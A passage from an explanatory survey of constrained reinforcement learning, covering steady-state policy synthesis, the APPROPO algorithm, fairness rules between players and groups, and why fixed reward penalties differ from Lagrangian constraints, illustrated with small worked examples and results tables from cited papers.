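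This division can produce a policy whose frequencies differ from x. In an example from Atia and colleagues, simplified here to two states, an agent in A or B can stay, for a reward of 1, or move to the other state, for no reward. It starts in each state with probability 1/2. One optimal solution has x(A, stay) = 1/3, x(B, stay) = 2/3 and y(A, move) = 1/6, which means that a third of the runs that start in A move to B, and after that every agent stays where it is. But because x is positive in both states, the division ignores y and returns the policy "always stay", which gives frequencies of 1/2 and 1/2. This policy would break a rule that caps the time in A at 0.4, even though x satisfies it.

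*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) explains that the program's solutions are exactly the expected long-run frequencies that policies with memory can achieve. In the example, one bit of memory is enough. An agent that starts in A moves to B with probability 1/3, and the bit records that it has since settled for good. *LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis* (Kretínský, 2021) uses a single linear program to find the best policy with memory in polynomial time. The method also accepts rules about the order of events, such as fetching a watering can before approaching a fire.

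Bals and colleagues built that method into their tool and tried it on a 3 × 3 grid with this watering-can rule. The agent earned a reward for each step in either of two burning cells and had to spend at least 25% of its time at home. The tool found a maximum average reward of 0.5, with a policy that ends in one of two disconnected cycles. Half of all runs end up going back and forth between home and a neighbouring cell, and the other half between the two fires. The agent therefore spends 25% of its time at home on average, although in half the runs it never returns there. An option in the tool rules out such splits by searching only for policies that settle into a single cycle or group of states.

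### Keeping each region in one piece

Atia and colleagues look for stationary policies instead, which need no memory. They first find the closed regions in the map of possible moves, taking those in which every state can be reached from every other. They then force the long-run frequencies of all states outside these regions to zero. Finally, they require the policy to keep each region in one piece, so that an agent inside it cannot get stuck in one of several separate parts. Under that condition, they prove, the policy's long-run frequencies equal the table x. They offer three ways of imposing it:

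- The edge-preserving program gives every action in a region a small positive frequency, at least 0.0001 in the tests. It is simple, but it wastes time on useless actions.
- The class-preserving program requires the agent to keep visiting every state in a region, though it need not use every action. Additional unknowns check that each state can still reach the others.
- The third method requires only that each region keep exactly one group of states that the agent revisits forever. It solves the program without any connection requirement and looks for a set of states that the solution never leaves for the rest of the region. If there is one, it adds the constraint that the agent must sometimes leave that set, and solves again.

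The third method always finishes, but the policy it finds may not be the best of its kind. In the A and B example, any of the three methods makes the agent change states occasionally. An agent that leaves A with probability 0.002 and B with probability 0.001 spends a third of its time in A and loses almost no reward.

The main test environment is Frozen Islands, an 8 × 8 grid divided into one large island and two small ones. The agent starts on the large island and cannot return once it reaches a small one. It slips sideways on 10% of its moves. On each small island, the agent must spend at least 25% of its time in cells with logs, at least 5% at the canoe site and at least 10% at the fishing site. Time spent fishing earns the reward. These requirements apply to all runs together. Since every run ends on one island, no single run can meet the requirements for both small islands.

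| Method | Logs, islands 1 and 2 | Canoes, islands 1 and 2 | Reward in the table | Reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-preserving | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Class-preserving | 0.26, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.361 | 0.361 |
| One group per region | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| Kallenberg's program | 0.17, 0.36 | 0.04, 0.07 | 0.362 | 0.328 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9999 | 0.18, 0.15 | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.362 | 0.553 |

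All three repaired methods met the limits and earned the reward their tables predicted. The policy from Kallenberg's program broke two limits on the first island and earned less than predicted. The discounted program broke all four limits on logs and canoes, and its extra reward came from fishing during time the limits required for them. Its table is correct for discounted shares, but an agent can meet a discounted limit by collecting logs early and then staying at a fishing site. At γ = 0.999, its policy spent 4% of its long-run time at the first island's logs and none at the second's.

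States that the agent leaves forever have a long-run frequency of zero, so this frequency does not measure how often the agent visits them before leaving. Atia and colleagues instead constrain the expected number of visits to these states, which is recorded in table y. In a second test on the islands, the agent had to make at least 10 visits to tools, 12 to fuel and 15 to supplies before leaving the large island. The policies from the repaired methods made at least 18, 15 and 20 visits. Kallenberg's program predicted similar numbers, but its policy made only about 6, 4 and 6.

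How much reward the simpler repairs lose depends on the map. In the Toll Collector environment, an agent chooses one of three cities and earns a reward on only two of its many roads. An edge-preserving policy must use every road, so its loss grows with the square of the number of places in the city. A class-preserving policy must visit every place but can choose its roads, so its loss grows in proportion to that number. The third method can use only the two rewarded roads. The differences shrink when the bands require a lot of time in unrewarding places anyway. On a 128 × 128 grid of islands (16,384 states), the edge-preserving program took about 20 seconds and the class-preserving one about 16 minutes.

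### A frequency that needs unlimited memory

Some frequencies are impossible to reach exactly without unlimited memory. *Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents* (Jonáš, Kučera and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three vertices in a row. The agent can stay at v₁ or v₃ for any length of time, but it must pass through v₂ to move between them. The target is (0.5, 0, 0.5), meaning half its time at each end and none in the middle. The frequencies must hold on almost every run, so tossing a coin at the start and staying at one end does not meet the target.

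A memoryless policy can get arbitrarily close to the target frequencies. Suppose the agent leaves either end with probability ε at each step, and goes from v₂ to either end with equal probability. Its frequency at v₂ is then ε/(1 + ε), and the rest is split equally between the ends. At ε = 0.01 the frequencies are about (0.495, 0.010, 0.495). They never equal the target, because any positive ε gives v₂ a positive frequency, and at ε = 0 the agent never leaves the end where it starts.

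To reach the target exactly, the agent must keep switching between v₁ and v₃ forever, but less and less often. In round n, for example, it can stay n steps at v₁ and then n steps at v₃. After N rounds it has spent about N² steps at v₁ and v₃ and about 2N at v₂, so the share of time at v₂ tends to zero. The agent has to count the rounds, which takes more than any finite memory because the count grows without limit.

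The stays must not grow too quickly either. If each stay is twice as long as the last, the share of time at v₁ keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, so the agent has no long-run frequency there. Long-run frequencies always exist for stationary policies, but *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) notes that they need not exist when policies may depend on the whole history.

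In practice, allowing a small tolerance removes the problem. For one agent, Jonáš and colleagues report that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether any policy meets given lower and upper bounds for every state, and that memoryless policies come arbitrarily close to any achievable frequencies. Neither result holds for teams of agents that share the visits. Bals and colleagues' tool lets the user limit the average number of steps between visits to a required state. It then computes the smallest amount by which the limits must be loosened for a finite-memory policy to meet them.

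### APPROPO: convex rules with an ordinary learner

The methods for steady-state planning need a known model and linear constraints. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) introduced APPROPO (approachability-based policy optimization), an algorithm that needs neither. It accepts any convex constraint on expected totals and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn policies.

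At each step the agent observes a vector of measurements z instead of a single reward. One entry might be 1 when the agent hits a rock, and another might be the distance it has just travelled. A policy's long-term measurement z̄(π) is the expected discounted sum of these vectors. If z has one entry per state, equal to 1 when the agent is there, then z̄(π) is the unscaled state occupancy. The designer supplies a convex target set C, and the algorithm looks for behaviour whose long-term measurement lies in C. Bands, distance limits and entropy limits can all be written as such sets.

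The algorithm treats the search as a game between two players. For a suitable set Λ of vectors no longer than 1,

distance from z̄ to C = the maximum of λ · z̄ over λ in Λ.

One player chooses λ to make this product large, which means finding the direction in which the current behaviour misses the target most. The other player chooses a policy to make it small. With λ fixed, the policy player's problem is an ordinary one: maximise the expected total of the reward −λ · z. Each round has four steps:

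1. The λ-player announces λ.
2. A standard reinforcement learner trains a policy on the reward −λ · z.
3. The algorithm runs that policy several times to estimate its long-term measurement.
4. The λ-player adds a small multiple of the estimate to λ and moves the result back into Λ if it has left the set.

The update in step 4, online gradient descent, is a no-regret method: over many rounds, the λ-player's average result approaches that of the best fixed λ in hindsight. When a no-regret player repeatedly faces an opponent who gives the best response each time, the averages of their choices converge to a solution of the game. After T rounds, the distance of the average behaviour from C is at most

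(smallest achievable distance) + (B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁,

where B is the greatest length of a measurement vector, ε₀ is the reinforcement learner's error and ε₁ is the estimation error. The middle term shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The other two errors remain however long the algorithm runs. At γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, but the unscaled occupancies also sum to 100. As a share of the agent's time, the middle term for B = 1 is therefore about 0.1 after 100 rounds.

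This bound applies to sets that contain every non-negative multiple of their members. Miryoosefi and colleagues extend it to any bounded, closed convex set by adding one constant entry to the measurement vector, which makes the bound slightly looser. The basic algorithm addresses only the constraints. To maximise a reward as well, one can add a minimum reward as another constraint and use binary search to find the highest feasible minimum.

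APPROPO outputs a mixture of all T policies, and the agent draws one at the start of each run. Suppose each of the two stations must have an occupancy between 0.2 and 0.3. In every round, the reward favours the station that is short of visits, and the learner responds with "always L" or "always R". A roughly equal mixture satisfies the bands on average, but in any one run the agent never visits one of the stations. Averaging the occupancy tables, where they are available, gives a single stationary policy, here p = 0.5.

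Miryoosefi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small rover grid. The rover starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right without hitting a rock. An episode ends at a rock, at the goal or after 300 steps, and 5% of the time a random action replaces the chosen one. The rover pays a small penalty for each step, and γ is 0.99. There were three constraints:

- The discounted probability of hitting a rock must be at most 0.2.
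- The reward must be at least −0.17.
- In one version of the test, the Euclidean distance between the rover's visits and uniform coverage of the upper-right triangle of the grid, leaving out rocks, must be at most 0.12.

Miryoosefi and colleagues compared APPROPO with RCPO, which adjusts a penalty on the constraint during learning and cannot enforce the coverage rule. On average over 25 runs, both versions of APPROPO met the safety limit and reached a reward similar to RCPO's after about 8,000 steps in the environment. The version with the coverage rule also spread its visits more widely. They set the coverage limit at 0.12 so that the version without the rule would not meet it by chance. The reward comparison is less informative, because they set the minimum reward at −0.17, slightly below RCPO's final reward, and APPROPO's objective did not favor exceeding that minimum.

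More recent work has tried to replace the mixture with a single policy. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) maximises entropy under constraints by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of any violation. It proves bounds on both lost entropy and constraint violation for the last policy the algorithm produces. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports that this method needs roughly 1/ε⁶ samples to reach error ε, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many. The second paper's own guarantee, for a concave objective without explicit constraints, still applies to a mixture.

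## How is fairness between players or groups written?

Ceilings, floors and targets each limit the occupancy of one state or one set of states. A fairness rule compares two. Let S₁ be the states in which the lights at a crossroads are green in one direction, and S₂ the states in which they are green in the other. The rule is that the summed occupancies d(S₁) and d(S₂) may differ by at most ε:

|d(S₁) − d(S₂)| ≤ ε.

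The constraint |d(S₁) − d(S₂)| ≤ ε is equivalent to two linear inequalities, d(S₁) − d(S₂) ≤ ε and d(S₂) − d(S₁) ≤ ε, so it fits into the linear program. When ε = 0, they reduce to the equation d(S₁) = d(S₂).

In the two-station example, d(L) = d(R) requires p = 0.5. The return is then 4.74 × 2 = 9.47 (0.947 in the scaled form), compared with 14.2 without the rule. Allowing d(L) and d(R) to differ by up to ε raises the best return to 9.47 + 10ε, so ε = 0.1 gives 10.5.

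Exact equality can rule out behaviour that most people would call fair. Suppose the agent uses one bit of memory to alternate between the stations, starting with L. Discounting gives earlier visits more weight, so d(L) = 0.262 and d(R) = 0.212, a gap of 0.05. Choosing the first station by coin toss removes the gap, and so does using long-run averages instead of discounting.

### Marking who gets the resource

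Fairness between players needs a record of what each player gets. For example, suppose robots 1 and 2 share a strip of three cells, with their homes at opposite ends and a charging cell in the middle. A robot that moves to the charger stays for one step and then goes home. A robot can set out only when both are at home. The joint policy then sends robot 1 with probability p₁, robot 2 with probability p₂, or neither.

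The state records where both robots are, so it already shows who is charging. Writing d₁ and d₂ for the occupancies of "robot 1 is charging" and "robot 2 is charging", the flow constraints give

d₁ = 0.9p₁ / (1 + 0.9(p₁ + p₂)) and d₂ = 0.9p₂ / (1 + 0.9(p₁ + p₂)).

If one of the robots always goes, then p₁ + p₂ = 1, and these are the occupancies of the two stations with p₁ in place of p. Equal access to the charger is written as the linear constraint d₁ = d₂.

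Sometimes the joint action shows who benefits, as when a server chooses whose jobs to run or, in a game that Zhang and colleagues use, when hunters choose whether to leave the village. The designer then adds up x(s,a) over the joint actions that serve each player. With many players, the designer can add two unknowns, m and M, instead of comparing every pair, and require m ≤ dᵢ ≤ M for every player i and M − m ≤ ε.

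Unequal shares are just as easy to write. If robot 2 needs three times as much charging as robot 1, the rule is d₂ = 3d₁. In general, the rule stays linear if it divides each player's occupancy by a fixed measure of need and requires the results to be equal.

Comparing rates is harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) requires two groups to have nearly the same approval rate among their qualified members at every step. Each rate is one occupancy divided by another, and a limit on the difference between two such ratios is generally neither linear nor convex. Comparing each rate to a fixed number r instead gives linear constraints. For example, group 1's rate is at least r if its approvals of qualified members are at least r times its qualified members. A designer can require both rates to lie between r and r + ε, solve the program for a series of values of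 r, and keep the best result.

### Equal visits, unequal benefit

Suppose each step of charging is worth 3 to robot 1 and 1 to robot 2. Equal visits then give robot 1 a return of 7.1 and robot 2 a return of 2.4. A designer who cares about benefit should compare returns instead of visits. Each player's return Vᵢ is linear in occupancy, so V₁ = V₂ is also a linear equation, and it differs from the equal-visit rule only in the weights on the entries of the table.

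Economists and network engineers often make fairness the objective instead of a constraint. Four common choices are:

- Max-min fairness maximises the lowest return. As a linear program, it maximises an extra unknown t subject to Vᵢ ≥ t for every player.
- Proportional fairness maximises Σ log Vᵢ. This picks the same policy as maximising the product of the returns, which is one of the measures in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).
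- α-fairness maximises Σ Vᵢ^(1−α)/(1 − α), where α > 0 sets how much the worse-off count. It approaches the plain sum as α falls to 0, proportional fairness as α approaches 1, and max-min fairness as α grows without limit.
- The generalised Gini function sorts the returns and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest return.

For the shared charger, the choices lead to these policies:

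| Aim | p₁ | Robot 1's return | Robot 2's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1 | 14.2 | 0 | 14.2 |
| Highest total with equal visits | 0.5 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| Proportional fairness | 0.5 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| α-fairness, α = 2 | 0.37 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Max-min fairness | 0.25 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

The Gini function produces only two outcomes here. Robot 1 gets every charge if the weight on the lower return is below 0.75, and the two returns are equal if the weight is above 0.75.

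Max-min fairness only makes sense if the players' rewards are in comparable units. If robot 2's designer rescales its rewards so that a charge counts as 3 instead of 1, max-min fairness moves p₁ from 0.25 to 0.5, although nothing has changed for either robot. Such rescaling does not affect proportional fairness, because multiplying a return by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm. Equal visits require no reward figures, which is the best argument for them when nobody can say what a visit is worth to each player.

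### Fair returns as a convex program

Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that max-min, proportional and α-fairness are concave in occupancy. This holds because returns are linear in occupancy, and the minimum, the logarithm and the α-fair function are concave. Finding the fairest policy is therefore a convex program, like maximising entropy. The paper considers a central controller that acts for all players in episodes of fixed length, with a separate occupancy table for each step.

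Ordinary planning methods don't work for these objectives. A planner can maximise the sum of returns by adding up the players' rewards at each step and working backwards from the end of the episode. But the logarithm of a return does not split into a sum over steps. Whether robot 2 should charge now depends on each robot's expected return over the whole episode, including on paths that this run will not take.

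When the rewards and transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm of Ju and colleagues estimates them, raises the estimated rewards by a margin, as C-UCRL does, and lets the transition probabilities vary within a confidence range. It uses a larger table, with an entry for each combination of state, action and next state, because solving for occupancies and transition probabilities separately would introduce products of unknowns and make the program non-convex. In the larger table, the confidence ranges are linear constraints. The total shortfall from the fair optimum grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

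The experiments were tiny, with two states, two actions, two players and three-step episodes. Transition probabilities and rewards were random. Averaged over ten runs, the algorithm came very close to the optimum after about 550 episodes for all three fairness measures. The convex program grows with the number of states, so Ju and colleagues also give a version that trains a neural network by following the gradient of the fairness measure. For proportional fairness, this gradient weights each player's return by 1/Vᵢ, so a player with half another's return gets twice the weight.

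Under proportional fairness, and α-fairness with α ≥ 1, the objective falls to minus infinity when a player's return reaches zero. Ju and colleagues assume that every return stays above some positive minimum. Halving this minimum doubles their bound on the shortfall for proportional fairness and quadruples it for α = 2. Max-min fairness doesn't need the assumption. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) instead adds a positive constant ν to every return before applying the fairness function, but this changes what counts as fair. In the charger example, the best policy under proportional fairness becomes p₁ = 0.5 + ν/14.2, so robot 1 gets 57% of the charges at ν = 1 and all of them once ν reaches 7.1.

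### When fairness costs nothing

The amount by which a fairness rule lowers the best total is often called the price of fairness. At the charger, requiring equal visits lowers the total by 4.7 points, and requiring equal returns lowers it by 7.1. The total falls because a charge is worth more to one robot than to the other. If a charge were worth 2 to either robot, the total would be 9.47 for every p₁, and neither rule would lower it.

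Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, prove that when any number of identical players share limited resources, such as taxis competing for passengers, a designer can maximise the total return and then remove any favouritism between players without lowering that total. Because the players are identical, exchanging their labels in any policy's occupancy table gives another valid table, and so does averaging the tables for all possible labellings. In the averaged table, every player's return equals the average return in the original table, so the total is unchanged. The resulting policy is also optimal for every fairness measure that is concave, doesn't depend on the players' labels, never falls when a player's return rises, and equals c when every player's return is c. Max-min fairness and the generalised Gini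 function meet these conditions, as does α-fairness after rescaling.

Treating players as interchangeable also shrinks the problem, since the planner needs to know only how many players are in each state. Ten machines with three levels of wear have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states but only 66 possible sets of counts. If the policy replaces two of four equally worn machines, it must choose the two at random to avoid favouritism. Only expected returns are equal, so one taxi driver may still earn much more than another in any one run.

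### Many overlapping groups

Group fairness replaces players with groups of states, such as the neighbourhoods where an agency sends disaster relief. A group's return is the total reward the agent earns in that group's states. This return is linear in occupancy, so requiring a minimum return for each group adds one linear constraint per group.

Fairness constraints become difficult to handle when there are many groups. Suppose a relief agency serves old and young people in the north and the south. It can divide its help equally by age and equally by region while helping only the old in the north and the young in the south. To prevent this, it needs to set a minimum amount of help for each combination of age and region. With d yes-or-no attributes, there are about 2ᵈ combinations, which is more than a million for d = 20.

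Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, avoid listing every group. Like APPROPO, their method is a game between two players. A regulator finds the group furthest below its minimum and puts extra weight on the reward in that group's states. A learner then trains an ordinary policy on the reweighted reward. The method assumes that a separate algorithm can solve the search for the worst-off group. With such an algorithm and a good reinforcement learner, the number of rounds in one version grows polynomially with d, even when there are very many states. Eaton and colleagues tested a simpler version, which is proven to converge but has no useful limit on how long that takes.

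They tested it on a small network in which the agent moves between nodes or stays where it is. The nodes fall into three groups according to how many connections they have, and each step in a node of the first, second or third group earns 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Without a fairness rule, the best policy is to go to a well-connected node and stay there. The test required each group to receive at least 0.04 per step on average. Groups with lower rewards need more visits to reach that level, so the agent has to spend at least 40% of its time in the first group, 20% in the second and 13% in the third.

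All three groups reached the minimum after a few rounds. The agent then divided its time almost evenly among the nodes, except for one that it visited much more often because it was the only member of its group. Raising the minimum brought the groups' rewards closer together and lowered the total reward. Every node belonged to exactly one group, so the experiment did not test overlapping groups, which the method was designed to handle.

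As with APPROPO, the result is a mixture of policies, and any one of them may neglect a group badly. Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only the shortfalls, as in hard violation.

### Sharing the work

Fairness can also apply to burdens. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, train three simulated hospital workers to resuscitate a patient together while sharing the work. They measure balance with Jain's index, which comes from computer networking. If worker i has completed wᵢ tasks and there are n workers, the index is

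F(w) = (Σ wᵢ)² / (n Σ wᵢ²).

It equals 1 when everyone does the same amount and 1/n when one worker does everything. The requirement F(w) ≥ τ is equivalent to

√(Σ wᵢ²) ≤ Σ wᵢ / √(nτ),

which describes a cone and is convex in the workloads. If the wᵢ are expected workloads, which are linear in occupancy, the rule is convex in occupancy too. The algorithm uses the tasks completed so far in each run instead, and requires the discounted average of τ − F to be at most zero. Once the state includes the task counts, that is an ordinary linear cost limit.

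During training, AdaFair-MARL subtracts a penalty for imbalance from the reward. It raises the weight on the penalty while the constraint is broken and lowers it while the constraint holds, up to a cap of 20. Ekpo and colleagues compared it with fixed penalty weights over five runs of each method:

| Method | Task success | Mean Jain's index | Reported share of episodes meeting τ |
|---|---|---|---|
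| No penalty | 0.83 | 0.33 | – |
| Fixed weight 10 | 0.87 | 0.43 | – |
| Fixed weight 30 | 0.90 | 0.47 | – |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The last two columns cannot describe the same index in the same episodes. If 99% of episodes had reached an index of 0.75, the mean would be at least 0.74, but it is 0.67. At τ = 0.65, every episode reportedly met the threshold, yet the mean is below it. The near-perfect satisfaction rates are therefore weak evidence that the constraint worked.

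The mean index is more informative, and it improves clearly at τ = 0.85. However, the penalty weight ended at its cap in every run at that setting, a sign that the constraint was still being broken during training. The indices of 0.64 and 0.67 also indicate quite unequal work. With three workers, the index is 0.67 when two share the work equally and the third does nothing.

### Equality when nobody is served

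If no worker completes any task, Jain's index is undefined, but the cone inequality holds because both sides are zero. Other equality rules have the same flaw. At the charger, p₁ = p₂ = 0 makes visits and returns equal because they are all zero. Zhang and colleagues' fairness objective minimises the gap between two occupancies, so a charger that nobody uses scores as well as one that the robots share equally.

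A reward for serving people often prevents this, but not always. Suppose robot 2 blocks a corridor while it charges, so the team loses a net 4 points for each step it charges, while each step of charging robot 1 still earns 3. Under equal visits, each pair of charging steps loses 1 point, so the best policy charges neither robot. The rule lowers the team's return from 14.2 to 0, and robot 2 still never charges.

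Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) finds that fairness methods for machine learning have the same problem, sometimes achieving equality only by making everyone worse off, and argues that "equality should aim to make people better off". It instead proposes minimum rates for every group, which correspond to floors on occupancy. Requiring d₁ ≥ 0.1 and d₂ ≥ 0.1 gives the team a return of 7.2, and both robots get to charge. Also requiring equal visits would lower the return to −1 without giving robot 2 any more time at the charger.

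Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment*, define fairness as a floor on the long-run share of time spent in each state. In one of their examples, a server would otherwise always put its highest-paying client first. Floors on the states in which the other clients have few jobs waiting guarantee those clients some service. In a three-state test, the best unconstrained policy earned a reward of 0.526 per step and spent 9.1% of its time in the least-visited state. When they set a floor of 25% for that state, their learning algorithm approached both the floor and the best reward possible under it. The best possible reward fell as they raised the floor from 10% to 30%.

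Sometimes no policy can meet every floor. Ghalme and colleagues suggest adding a low-reward action that moves the agent to a random state. With n states, this makes any set of floors below 1/n feasible. The method works for a server that can reset itself, but not for a robot, which cannot jump to a random cell.

Max-min fairness also avoids levelling down, without requiring a chosen floor. Eaton and colleagues write that every group does better under it than under any policy with equal returns. "At least as well" would be accurate, since the two approaches can give the same result, as in the table for the shared charger. They differ when something limits the worst-off player. If robot 2's battery is so small that d₂ cannot exceed 0.1, its return is at most 1. Requiring equal returns then limits robot 1 to 1 as well, and the charger is idle most of the time. Under max-min fairness, with ties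 decided by the total, robot 2 still gets 1 and robot 1 gets 11.2.

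## Can a penalty in the reward do the work of a constraint?

The usual way to keep an agent out of a state is to subtract from its reward for each visit. This requires no constraint, and any standard learning algorithm can handle it. In the two-station example, however, no fixed penalty has the same effect as the rule d(L) ≤ 0.1.

Suppose the designer subtracts c points for each step at L. A step at L is then worth 3 − c, while a step at R is still worth 1, so the return after the deduction is 4.74[1 + (2 − c)p]. The return rises with p if c is below 2, falls if c is above 2, and is the same for every p if c is 2.

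| | Best p | d(L) | Return before deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1.9 | 1 | 0.474 | 14.2 |
| Penalty of 2 | Any | 0 to 0.474 | 4.74 to 14.2 |
| Penalty of 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Rule d(L) ≤ 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.1 | 6.74 |

In larger problems, the agent jumps from one deterministic policy to another several times as the penalty rises. If the limit falls between the occupancies produced by two successive policies, no penalty makes the agent meet it exactly. The right penalty also depends on the rewards. If the designer doubles every reward, the critical penalty becomes 4, but the rule d(L) ≤ 0.1 needs no change.

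*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the same jumps in a security problem, where a defender plants decoys to change what an attacker finds rewarding. A small error about the attacker's rewards can sharply reduce the defender's payoff. If several plans are equally good for the attacker, the defender's payoff depends on which one the attacker picks. The paper's solution is to choose rewards well away from such ties. For the two stations, that means a penalty safely above 2, which keeps the agent within the limit but gives up the 2 points of return that the limit would have allowed.

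### The multiplier as a price

The critical value of 2 is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. The Lagrangian method drops the constraint, charges λ for each unit of occupancy at L, and refunds the charge on the permitted 0.1. In the scaled form, the agent then maximises

0.474 + 2d(L) + λ(0.1 − d(L)).

The highest value any policy can reach is 1.047 at λ = 1, 0.674 at λ = 2 and 0.774 at λ = 3. The lowest maximum over all λ is 0.674, which is also the best scaled return under the constraint. This equality is called strong duality, and it holds for every finite constrained MDP in which some policy can meet the limits, because the problem is a linear program.

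The multiplier also measures how much the best scaled return rises per unit of loosening in the limit. Loosening the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 raises that return from 0.674 to 0.694, or 2 units of reward per unit of occupancy. The agent gains the same 2 units by replacing a step at R with a step at L. If the limit is 0.474 or more, loosening it gains nothing and the multiplier is zero.

Knowing the right penalty weight is still not enough to find a policy that solves the constrained problem. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that it is enough the "scalarization fallacy". With a fixed weight, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal for it. But in the two-station example, neither deterministic policy solves the constrained problem. The policy with p = 0.211 does, but every policy is optimal at a weight of 2, so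 maximizing the penalized reward does not single it out.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy wins the same amount on average, but only the even mix is safe if the opponent adapts. Similarly, the constrained solution is the only policy under which the price would not change. Kushwaha and colleagues mention in passing that the solution may have to be a mixture of policies when the best policy at the right price is not unique. That best policy is never unique when the limit forces the agent to randomise.

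### Adjusting the price during learning

Lagrangian learning methods start without knowing the price and adjust it as they go. They raise λ when the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent stays below:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(d(L) − 0.1)),

where α is the step size. Suppose the agent finds the best policy after every update, with α = 0.1 and λ starting at 0. At first it always goes to L, which adds 0.037 to λ each round. After 54 rounds λ passes 2 and the agent switches to always going to R. Now λ falls by 0.01 a round until it drops below 2, and the agent switches back. The policy alternates between the two extremes forever.

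The average of these policies does converge. Each update changes λ by α times that round's excess over the limit. Adding up T updates and dividing by αT gives

average excess = (final λ − initial λ) / (αT).

Because λ stays close to 2, the average excess is about 0.02 after 1,000 rounds and 0.002 after 10,000. The share of rounds in which the agent goes to L therefore approaches 0.211. As with APPROPO, the result is a mixture of policies.

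Szepesvári suggests another solution, which is to change the policy in small steps and adjust the penalty weight faster. In a simulation with one state and two actions, only the slower variable converged. When the penalty weight was slower, the policy kept swinging between its deterministic extremes. According to Szepesvári, nearly all papers on constrained MDPs that used two speeds had made the penalty weight the slower variable. When the policy was slower, it did converge in the simulation, but it took a long time, and Szepesvári knew of no complete proof for this approach.

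RCPO, the algorithm that Miryoosefi and colleagues compared with APPROPO, is one of the methods that change the penalty weight λ more slowly than the policy. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) introduced it for neural networks in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. The agent learns from the reward r − λc, where c is the cost. Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy converges to one that meets the limit, but not that it is the best such policy. Their proof relies on several assumptions, including the strong one that a policy already meets the limit wherever small changes to it can no longer reduce the penalty.

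"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its method, RCPO, on six simulated robots whose average motor torque must stay below 25%. The table lists torque, then reward, for three fixed penalty weights and for the learned weight.

| Robot | Weight 0.00001 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 37.4%, 65 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 28.4%, 3,199 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
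| Hopper | 31.4%, 1,768 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.1%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-Cheetah | 40.8%, 2,462 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 35.9%, 1,234 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

A fixed weight of 0.1 works well for the Ant, earns the Half-Cheetah no reward, and leaves the Swimmer and the Humanoid above the limit. The learned weight slightly exceeded the limit on three robots and stayed within it on the others. It did badly on the Walker compared with training without a penalty, which gave a torque of 24.6% and a reward of 3,364. The comparison also puts fixed weights at a disadvantage, because Tessler and colleagues tried none between 0.00001 and 0.1. A finer search might have found a good weight for each robot, but the designer would have to repeat it for each new robot.

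### Penalising the total instead of each visit

A fixed penalty fails because it subtracts the same amount for every visit, however many there are. A penalty that depends on the total avoids this problem. Suppose the designer subtracts w × max(0, d(L) − 0.1) from the scaled return. Each extra unit of d(L) then raises the penalised return by 2 below the limit and lowers it by w − 2 above the limit. For any w greater than 2, the agent therefore does best exactly at the limit, where p = 0.211.

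Whether a penalty can enforce equality exactly depends on its shape. For the fairness rule d(L) = d(R), let g be the gap d(L) − d(R). The scaled return is 0.947 + g. If the designer subtracts w × g², the maximum is at g = 1/(2w), so a weight of 10 gives a gap of 0.05 and p = 0.553. This solution is unique, unlike the tie that a fixed penalty produces, but it does not reach equality. A weight of 100 gives p = 0.505, and no finite weight gives 0.5, because near equality the squared penalty is too flat to offset the gain from going to L. A penalty of w × |g| gives exact equality for any w above 1, but its corner at zero is harder for gradient methods to handle.

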